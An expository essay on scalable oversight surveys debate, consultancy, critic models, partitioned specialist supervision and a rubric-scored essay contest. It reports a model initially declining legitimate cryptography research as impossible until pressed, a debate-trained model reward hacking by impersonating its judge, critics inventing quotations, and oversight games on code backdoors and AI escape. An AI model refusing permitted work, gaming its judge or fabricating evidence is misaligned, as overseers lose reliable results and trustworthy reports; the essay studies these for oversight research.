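One group of researchers tested different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

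In more than 95% of these arrangements, the person received the AI's input and made the final decision, which is closer to marking than to steering. The combination beat the stronger partner by 0.19 when people produced something open-ended, such as text or images, but fell short by 0.27 when they chose from fixed options. The difference was significant, but the gain on open-ended tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could have been zero. The gain is also an average, so it does not show how people do when they steer a system that is better than they are.

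### Whether expertise multiplies results

Some users of AI hope that domain skill multiplies what a person gets from a model. If it does, an expert's lead over a novice should grow as models improve. If skill only adds a fixed amount, the lead should stay the same, and if the model increasingly supplies the expert's knowledge, the lead should shrink. The meta-analysis cannot distinguish these possibilities, because that would require giving experts and novices the same tasks with models of different strength. In some of the studies that Ma and colleagues review, less experienced workers gained most from AI, and in others, experts did. In one, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

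Two cases in mathematics suggest that mathematicians' guidance during the work became less necessary as models improved, though the comparison is rough because the problems and the people also changed. According to OpenAI, Ernest Ryu, a specialist in optimisation theory, worked with GPT-5 over many evenings and found its approaches interesting but caught mistakes in its reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI's staff still intervened by hand while a model attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished answers. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company later came to believe a simple prompting strategy could replace these interventions.

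The prompt that OpenAI used for the cycle double cover conjecture shows what skilled people still contributed. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any single line is removed has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. It had been open for about 50 years when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it.

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* begins with exact definitions and a list of partial results that would not count. It also lists errors to look for in any proposed proof, such as treating a path that repeats a line as a loop, or relying on a statement equivalent to the conjecture. Writing these parts required knowledge of graph theory.

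Most of the remaining instructions are about management. OpenAI told the model to run up to 64 agents on different approaches, keep most of them unaware of the current favourite approach, and have some of them attack every candidate proof. It also told the model to assume that a proof existed, work for at least eight hours before considering giving up, and return only with a proof that had survived these attacks. The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

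The prompt contains no idea for the proof. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. The definitions and warnings may have prevented some false proofs, but one successful run is not enough to tell whether the model needed them.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, used a single prompt to get GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. Price did not know the problem's history. Specialists had all begun with the same sequence of moves, but the model took a different route, so a specialist's guidance might have led it the wrong way.

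Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a longer project whose researchers were not experts in cryptography. They asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. At first the model made no serious attempt, responding that improvement was impossible. Over three days, one researcher sent it only three substantive messages. The researcher asked for new attacks instead of simple ones, refused to switch to an easier cipher and repeated that the goal was "proper research". The model found an attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven of its ten rounds, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

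None of those messages contained a cryptographic idea. But the researcher had also built the software in which the model proposed and tested hypotheses, and Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 on running it. The researcher was therefore very skilled at directing models, and had a large budget and a clear idea of which results would be worthwhile. This case is good evidence that a person can direct research in a field without being an expert in it, but weaker evidence that people without these advantages could do the same.

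### Knowing when the work is done

In several of these cases, expertise mattered more after the model had produced its answer. Price sent the solution to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had worked on the problem, found the model's proof so poorly written that an expert had to work out what it meant. Claude developed its attack on AES in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They and their colleagues spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and write the paper.

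Specialist developers can also misjudge their own model's work. OpenAI (2026) initially thought its attempt at the second First Proof problem was probably correct, but changed its view after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. A reader who does not know the earlier work in a field could easily miss other faults. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, for example, praised the cycle double cover proof but criticised its lack of citations.

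Software can do some of the checking. Price and Barreto routinely give the model its own solutions and have it look for errors until it finds none. However, Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that language models still miss many errors and find some that do not exist. Barreto therefore also had software translate the Erdős proof into Lean and check it there. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model itself wrote a Lean version of each argument. Some results in cryptography can be tested even more simply. Claude found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the researchers could run the attack and see that it worked.

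Because these checks can expose a failed proof or attack, someone without expertise can contribute usefully by telling a model to keep trying. The programmer who keeps asking for a more original reading of *Klara and the Sun* will also get new essays, and each may look more original than the last. Entrants in the essay contest at least have a rubric score to guide them, but a programmer working alone has no score to help decide which draft is better or when to stop.

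## Debate, critique and divided expertise

A programmer who can't rank several AI-written drafts of an essay on *Klara and the Sun* could get help judging them. A second AI system could argue against the first, a critic could list the essay's faults, or specialists could each judge the small part they know. The programmer would still decide, but on narrower questions than whether the essay is good.

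### Debate and consultancy

The two AI systems in a debate are usually copies of the same model, so neither is more skilled than the other. Each opens by arguing for its own answer, reads the other's argument, and replies for a fixed number of rounds before the judge picks the winner. When researchers use debate for training, they reward the winner and penalize the loser.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. It rests on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. A debater with a false answer must get every step of its argument past an equally capable opponent, who earns a reward for finding a flaw. The judge only has to settle a narrow dispute, such as whether a quotation appears in a novel. If the premise holds, models trained to win debates should learn to give the true answer, because it is the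 easiest to defend.

Debate can fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument so long that the honest debater can tell it is wrong but cannot find the error. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) presents a version of debate designed to deal with such arguments, though the work is theoretical. Debate also depends on one side lying. Two readings of a novel may both be defensible, and in that case the better advocate wins.

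Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for an assigned answer. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, where raters also don't hear from an opponent. Open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend, is closer to how a real assistant behaves.

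The results from 2018 to 2024 depended heavily on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In the 2018 experiments, debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information about them. In 2022, short debates about the QuALITY stories did not make human judges more accurate. In 2023, debates between skilled people who could quote from a story the judge had not read did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI debaters could help judges who had not seen the story, with human judges reaching 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and on those tasks debate did not consistently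 beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed that training models to debate could make their judges more accurate, which an earlier attempt had failed to show.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Experimenters can conveniently create a competence gap by hiding a story from the judge, but a superhuman system's advantage would not come from having read a document. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no text that was hidden from the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the human judges were members of the public with no expertise in the ten scientific and technological topics, which included mirror life and quantum computing.

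Participants first stated a general belief, for example about whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and gave their confidence. One pair asked them to choose whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them. They chose again after three rounds of debate, with at most 100 words per turn. In the debate on supersonic flights, the advocate of the false statement argued that a government cannot ban something that does not exist.

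Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgements from five conditions. They balanced each condition so that roughly half of the participants began with the wrong general belief.

| What participants did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
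| Read a debate before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After debate, the share of people choosing the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, the main result. Of the 92 people in this group, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, but consultancy raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%, a bigger increase than debate produced. An overseer who asks one persuasive model to explain itself may therefore become much more confident without becoming better informed.

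A gain of ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the headline sixteen. The 92 people behind the headline figure started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of their improvement only brought them up to chance. The two groups that later held discussions gained 11 and 4 points after reading the same kind of debate, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so they still got about two in five questions wrong.

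Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy, but nobody in the experiment actually voted. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and gave confident answers more weight. Ordinary majority voting could produce most of this gain. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will reach the right majority verdict with probability

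0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

In the all-human groups, real discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Confidence was more useful. Of the judgements people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were correct, but only 28% of all judgements were that confident.

### When AI judges benefit

Training models on debate verdicts requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will usually be another model. Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters, and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop too large to be chance. Other models barely changed. The researchers also told AI judges to hold a general belief, which was false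 half the time. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten points and GPT-4o by seven, but had no significant effect on the other leading models.

Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was 21 points more accurate than the people who had read debates. It already knew many of the facts in question, so an argument could correct fewer of its answers and mislead it on more.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found clearer benefits from debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, used the same proposer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge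 that approves everything scores badly.

Debate raised this score by between 7 and 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. It helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of those made without a critic, but only 16–31% of those made with one. The researchers' June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge has to be above some threshold of capability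 for debate to help.

There were only five pairs, and the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in each, so it is hard to say which mattered more. In the successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic. A judge who simply copied the critic would have done about as well, so deference could again explain much of the result.

Differences between the two experiments could explain their different findings on AI judges. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree, so its choice of side was evidence. Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, so one debater always argued for a falsehood and the choice of side gave the judge no information. A judge can also trace a program or a logic puzzle step by step, but it cannot check a claim about 1970s aviation policy against anything in the transcript. The judges that Carro and colleagues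 told to hold a false belief were instructed to argue from it, but also to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of them may have kept the belief because they were following the first instruction. Judging an essay on Ishiguro is more like judging the aviation claim than tracing the program, except where the dispute is about what the novel contains.

### Learning to exploit the judge

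Debate training rewards models for persuading the judge, which they can do without telling the truth. Like other training on a judge's approval, it can therefore teach them to exploit the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers or for claims that match the judge's existing beliefs.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them later. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

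Adding a critic, which earned whatever reward the solver lost, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy then stayed near its peak. Developers who have no answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more to them than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

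This is the best available reply to the objection, but it depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default produce players that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which also prevented critics from explaining subtle errors properly. They report that another group, training debaters on easier mathematics at around the same time, saw accuracy rise while exploitation of the judge got worse.

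The critic's instructions made little difference. Critics told to confirm correct solutions ended up quibbling as much as critics told to attack, because both earned the same reward for winning. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, critics routinely invented quotations, and the judge believed them. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made the judge more reliable again, although by then both sides were using capital letters and making accusations.

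Another reply is to use several judges, on the theory that a trick that works on one may fail on others. Carro and colleagues found that differences among the judges matter a great deal. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right gave up their answer during discussion in 16.5% of cases, while those who were wrong corrected theirs in only 8.6%. In panels that mixed models and personas, 11.1% gave up a right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one, so discussion favored the correct answer. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Nobody had trained the debaters to persuade these particular judges, so the experiment shows that a mixed panel can discuss a debate more sensibly but leaves open whether it is harder to exploit.

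### Finding flaws and inventing them

A critic can list the flaws in a piece of work and leave the rest to the overseer, without needing an opponent or a prize for winning. Its usefulness depends on recall, the share of the real flaws that it finds, and precision, the share of the flaws it reports that are real. Suppose an essay has ten flaws. A cautious critic that reports five, all real, has a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%. A more aggressive critic that reports twenty, nine of them real, has a recall of 90% and a precision of 45%.

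Invented flaws do more harm as the competence gap widens. A literary scholar would probably prefer the aggressive critic, because a scholar can quickly dismiss its eleven bad objections. The programmer can't tell those from the nine good ones, and may ruin sound passages by trying to fix them.

In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, with an adjustable trade-off between catching more bugs and inventing fewer problems. Contractors inserted bugs into programs, then rated critiques on whether they caught those bugs and whether they included invented bugs or trivial complaints. As McAleese and colleagues explained in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a model can raise its thoroughness scores just by writing long critiques that cover many points. OpenAI used a search over possible critiques to choose how aggressively the model looked for problems. On naturally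 occurring bugs, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because CriticGPT invented fewer problems.

OpenAI now runs a reviewer of this kind on a large scale, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of their post, the company favoured precision over recall because developers stop trusting a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that the model reviews every change to the company's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer did much better when it could read the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines.

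These are good signs that the comments are worth reading. But they come from professional programmers who can usually tell whether a comment is right, and they don't show which bugs the reviewer missed. The same Codex model writes and reviews code, so its reviews may miss the mistakes it didn't notice while writing.

How often a critic invents flaws seems to depend on what it is rewarded for. Elasky and colleagues' critics, which were free to agree, erred mostly by approving bad solutions, and judges who heard them rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critics that made up quotations were the ones that Kenton and colleagues had rewarded for winning. Rewarding a critic for the truth is difficult even with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing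 the judge of the correct verdict. Recognizing a flaw was evidently easier than getting a weaker judge to accept it.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

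Each question has K possible answers, and each answer falls within one specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the correct answer. If the specialist says no, they have ruled out one of the K − 1 wrong answers, each equally likely because the specialist was chosen at random.

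Let A be the model's accuracy, and let m be the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option. When the model is right, which happens with probability A, it can never match the ruled-out option, since that option is always wrong. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that same one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

m = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

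and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)m.

For example, suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions and picks the ruled-out option 20 times. Then m = 20/300, and A = 1 − 3 × 20/300 = 0.80. Yin and colleagues write their estimator as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option. Since q = 1 − m, the two formulas are equivalent, and theirs also gives 3 × 280/300 − 2 = 0.80.

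Nobody in this example knew the right answer to any of the 300 questions, yet the researchers can estimate how many the model got right, though not which ones. If accuracy is 80%, about 60 answers are wrong, and the specialists have exposed only the 20 that matched. The method can therefore help someone decide how far to trust a model in general, but usually not whether to accept a particular answer.

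The estimate is also less precise than one from a full answer key. Its variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n for n ruled-out options. In the example, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 300 correct answers. To match the precision of an answer key, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, which is 3.5 times as many in the example but 71 times as many with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues found the estimate so noisy for Japanese financial reports from 16 industries that they recommend combining it with whatever correct answers are available.

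Mistakes by the specialists do more damage than noise, because the formula multiplies them. Suppose that 2% of the ruled-out options are correct. With four options, a model that is 80% accurate would appear 76% accurate. With 16 options, it would appear 56% accurate, since each match counts fifteen times. Choosing the specialist at random is just as important. If specialists could choose which option to reject, they might pick the most obviously absurd one. A decent model would never choose that option, so it would look almost perfect.

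No specialists took part in the tests. Yin and colleagues made the ruled-out options from existing answer keys, so the tests show that the mathematics works but not how accurately real specialists would answer. They also used the estimates to choose between ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. The method needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to an essay. It suits work like tracing a fault in a large piece of software, where the engineers for each component can rule out their own.

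### Wider gaps and repeated checks

All of this help may become less effective as the system pulls further ahead of its judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to estimate how fast this happens. In chess, where these ratings come from, a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. They took models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had the models play four oversight games against one another. They then fitted lines to the results and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general rating were 400 points below the system's. They allowed for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still.

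The predicted success rate was 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code, and 9.4% for preventing an escape in a role-playing exercise. All four rates fell as the gap between overseer and AI widened. The debate figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. More encouragingly, at least on questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading judges. However, the debaters were following instructions to deceive, and nobody has run the chains of oversight that the calculation assumes.

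An overseer who cannot reliably judge an output in one step might still be able to combine many small judgements. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this is possible. Interactive proof is an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover and accepts a claim only if the claim passes enough checks. In the paper, the verifier is a person who sometimes gets a check wrong. For example, a conference organiser checks a long schedule from a language model for conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, compares each with the records, and rejects the schedule as soon as one fails.

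If a tenth of the requirements in a bad schedule are broken, it has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of passing 30 random checks. If the organiser also wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule has a 0.99³⁰, or 74%, chance of passing all 30. When only 1% of the requirements in the bad schedule are broken, the organiser needs about 300 checks for similar protection, and a perfect schedule passes all of those only 5% of the time. More checks make it more likely that false claims are caught, but also that true ones are wrongly rejected, so there may be no number of checks that keeps both kinds of error low.

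Small checks help if people make far fewer mistakes on them than on the whole task, which is not guaranteed. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, judges who each saw a single step of an argument caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps and their combined verdicts were unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations used only language models, and answers that survived questioning were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

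Random checks also work best when a claim is wrong in many places, but a long argument may be wrong in only one. The programmer could pick some of the essay's quotations at random and look them up in *Klara and the Sun*. If a tenth are fabricated, a few dozen checks will almost certainly find one. The programmer cannot check the interpretation's originality this way, because it does not break down into separate requirements like the accuracy of each quotation.

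## Rubric-scored essays as a stand-in for superhuman work

Literary analysis allows a sandwiching experiment on the kind of open-ended task that Bowman and colleagues had to leave out. Technical users may write worse about a novel than the models they direct, but a literary scholar knows what a good reading of a particular scene should include and can turn that knowledge into a marking scheme before anyone submits an essay.

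### The Klara contest

Will Penman's 2026 contest asked entrants to close-read a scene of about 1,000 words from *Klara and the Sun* and connect it to AI safety. Close reading means interpreting a text through details such as its word choice, voice and imagery. Penman wrote the rubric by hand, and an automated grader marks each of its 176 one-point items as met or not met. The prize was $1,000 of Penman's own money.

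Entrants could write with or without AI and could read a set of baseline essays by language models. They could submit a new version every 20 hours, which also let them tailor their essays to the score.

According to *What use is prompting if there's ASI*, Penman wanted to learn how good the essays could get when people guided models very skilfully but had no expertise in the humanities. If such people could get essays far better than the model writes by default, that would support the hope that human skill multiplies what a model can do. Penman also wanted to know which prompting techniques help and whether directing a more capable system is fun.

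### Forty-six more items

Penman published interim figures in summer 2026, with two weeks of the contest left. Together, the 23 baseline essays met 92 of the 176 items. About 200 submissions from some 60 entrants met those 92 and 46 more. No entrant met the other 38. Penman took the 46 as a sign that entrants were discovering new aspects of the task, not just remixing the public essays or what models write by default.

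Penman may be right, but 200 essays have many more chances to meet a rare item than 23 do. If a share p of all essays meets an item, the probability that at least one of n essays meets it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of essays that meet the item | At least once in 23 essays | At least once in 60 | At least once in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 9% | 21% | 55% |
| 1% | 21% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |

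The baselines would therefore probably miss an item that 1% of essays meet, and the entrants would probably meet it. This would happen even if every entrant had submitted a model's unedited response to the contest instructions.

Even rarer items could account for the published figures. The baselines missed 84 items, and the entrants met 46 of these, or 55%. If each of the 84 had a 0.4% chance of being met by any given essay, 200 essays would together meet about 46 of them on average.

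Mistakes by the grader can produce the same pattern. Suppose no essay meets an item, but the grader wrongly passes 1% of essays on it. The grader then has a 21% chance of crediting the item at least once in 23 essays, and an 87% chance in 200. A uniform error rate of 1% is too high to fit the results, since the grader would have credited the entrants with about 73 of the 84 items, but a rate of one wrong pass in 250 would be enough to explain them. The grader made about 35,200 separate decisions on the 200 submissions, and as few as 46 wrong ones could account for all the new items.

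These calculations treat the 200 submissions as independent, which they were not. Entrants submitted an average of about three versions each, and later versions probably kept much of the earlier text. Counting each entrant's versions as one essay leaves only 60 chances, so each of the 84 items would need a rate of about 1.3% to explain the result. That rate is still low enough for 23 baselines to miss most of the items. For grader errors, the full 200 may be the better count, because a small change in wording can change a borderline decision.

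The combined total also doesn't measure the quality of a typical essay. If each baseline met 60 items and each submission only 40, the baselines could still cover 92 items between them and the submissions 138. The entrants could read the baseline essays and borrow from them, so it is unsurprising that they matched all 92 of the baselines' items. The 38 items that nobody met may be insights that are hard to reach, or points that few good essays would have reason to make.

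### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare equal numbers of essays. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in samples of different sizes, and they solve it by drawing smaller samples at random from the larger one. Penman could repeatedly draw 23 of the submissions and count how many items each draw covers. If m of the 200 submissions met an item, the probability that a random draw of 23 includes at least one of them is

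1 − C(200 − m, 23) / C(200, 23),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If each of the 46 extra items appeared in only one submission, an average draw would contain about five of them. If each appeared in 20 submissions, it would contain more than 40. The interim figures fit either case, but only the second would suggest that entrants regularly wrote things the baselines did not.

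Scores for individual essays matter more, because someone directing a model needs one good essay rather than a large set that is good collectively. Comparing the winner with the best baseline would again favour the larger group. If both groups' scores followed the same normal distribution, the best of 200 essays would on average beat the best of 23 by about 0.8 standard deviations. Penman could instead compare the groups' average scores, using one submission per entrant.

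A higher average could have several causes. Entrants may have used stronger models or more computing time than the baselines, and some may have been literary scholars or written the essay themselves. The clearest evidence would come from entrants with no training in the humanities who saved the model's first essay before they started steering. That essay's score is what the entrant would get by deferring to the model. The researchers would then give the same model the same number of attempts without a person and see whether the steered essays scored higher. They would need to score all the essays with the same version of the grader, because Penman had recently improved the scoring process. A scholar should also read the passages that earned the 46 extra items and check that they deserve the credit.

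### Whether the gap exists

The contest simulates a competence gap only if the models are better than their users at literary analysis. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, provide some indirect evidence that models are better. They asked 400 crowdworkers to interpret three poems, including Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". For each poem, participants picked out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective, and an element of style, and explained how each contributed to the meaning. One group worked alone, another saw one AI interpretation beneath the poem, and a third could open up to three AI interpretations.

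Both groups with AI interpretations scored higher than the group without, so the model supplied something that lay readers could use and would often have missed. But every group consisted of people, so the experiment does not measure how far the model was ahead of them. About half of the participants who had AI interpretations reported not using them. Those who relied heavily on the AI did better on the task but enjoyed it less, which is relevant to Penman's question about fun. However, participants chose how much to rely on the AI, so the heavy users may already have differed from the others.

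The arrangement also needs a specialist who can recognise what the model gets wrong. In 2025, it was fairly easy to show that such specialists existed. On *KRISTEVA* (2025), a test of 1,331 multiple-choice questions adapted from university close-reading exercises, leading models scored between 49.7% and 69.7% and trailed experienced people on 10 of 11 tasks. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 open-ended questions about language and literature. Experts wrote an ideal answer to each question, and six of them graded the models' answers against these. Even the strongest models had trouble with ambiguity, literary style and misleading assumptions.

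One of the questions quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. Othello has no suspicions at that point in the play, and "wretch" was then a term of tenderness. A programmer could easily ask a question like this by accident and receive a persuasive essay on jealousy. Someone who knows the play would notice the false premise at once.

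Only two of the eleven people who wrote the questions were literary scholars, and the graders came from the same group, so a high score partly reflects agreement with the people who set the test. Literary texts often support several good readings. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes that tests of interpretation include several human answers and judge unexpected readings against the text itself. Penman's 176 rubric items reward only what they list, so a model that found a better reading outside that list would get no credit for it.

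### How lay and expert readers rate AI writing

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews earlier studies of AI fiction that seemed to contradict one another. Average readers often preferred AI writing, in one case to the work of canonical authors, while literary experts preferred professional human writers. The studies used different texts as well as different readers, so it was hard to tell which explained the conflicting results.

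In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading creative-writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old.

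The researchers report odds ratios, which here compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage a share s of the time, the odds ratio is (s / (1 − s))². An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, which is less extreme than 0.13 sounds.

| Judgements of writing quality | Expert readers | General readers |
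|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, odds ratio | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Prompted AI, approximate share of choices | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, agreement between readers (κ) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI, odds ratio | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Fine-tuned AI, share of choices | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, agreement between readers (κ) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Prompted models received instructions and examples. For the fine-tuned condition, the researchers also trained ChatGPT on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. The statistic κ measures agreement, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

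With prompted AI, which is what most users have, experts and general readers tended to have opposite preferences. General readers also hardly agreed with one another, so one of them could not have predicted another's choice, let alone an expert's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes a similar split with 131 lay judges and analyses the reasons readers gave. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, or said a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage's meaning.

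A programmer who chooses the draft that reads most smoothly may therefore choose the one a scholar would like least. That would be worse than choosing at random, and asking more lay readers would not fix it, because a majority vote strengthens whatever preference they share. However, the evidence comes from short pieces of fiction, and readers may judge literary criticism differently.

After fine-tuning, experts went from rejecting AI passages to preferring them, and agreed with one another more than before. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés and other habits that had put them off, so they had rejected prompted AI partly for mannerisms that developers can remove. In interviews with 21 of the writers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that many lost confidence in their own judgement when they learned that they had preferred AI writing. If experts find later models' writing as good as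 their own, they will no longer provide such a clear standard above the models' own level.

### Ranking the essays blind

One reader of Penman's post proposed checking the rubric after the contest by having someone read a random sample of the essays without looking at their scores, rank them by quality, and compare that ranking with the rubric's. If the rankings are similar, the score probably measures something a careful reader values. Otherwise, either the rubric leaves something out or the reader overlooked something.

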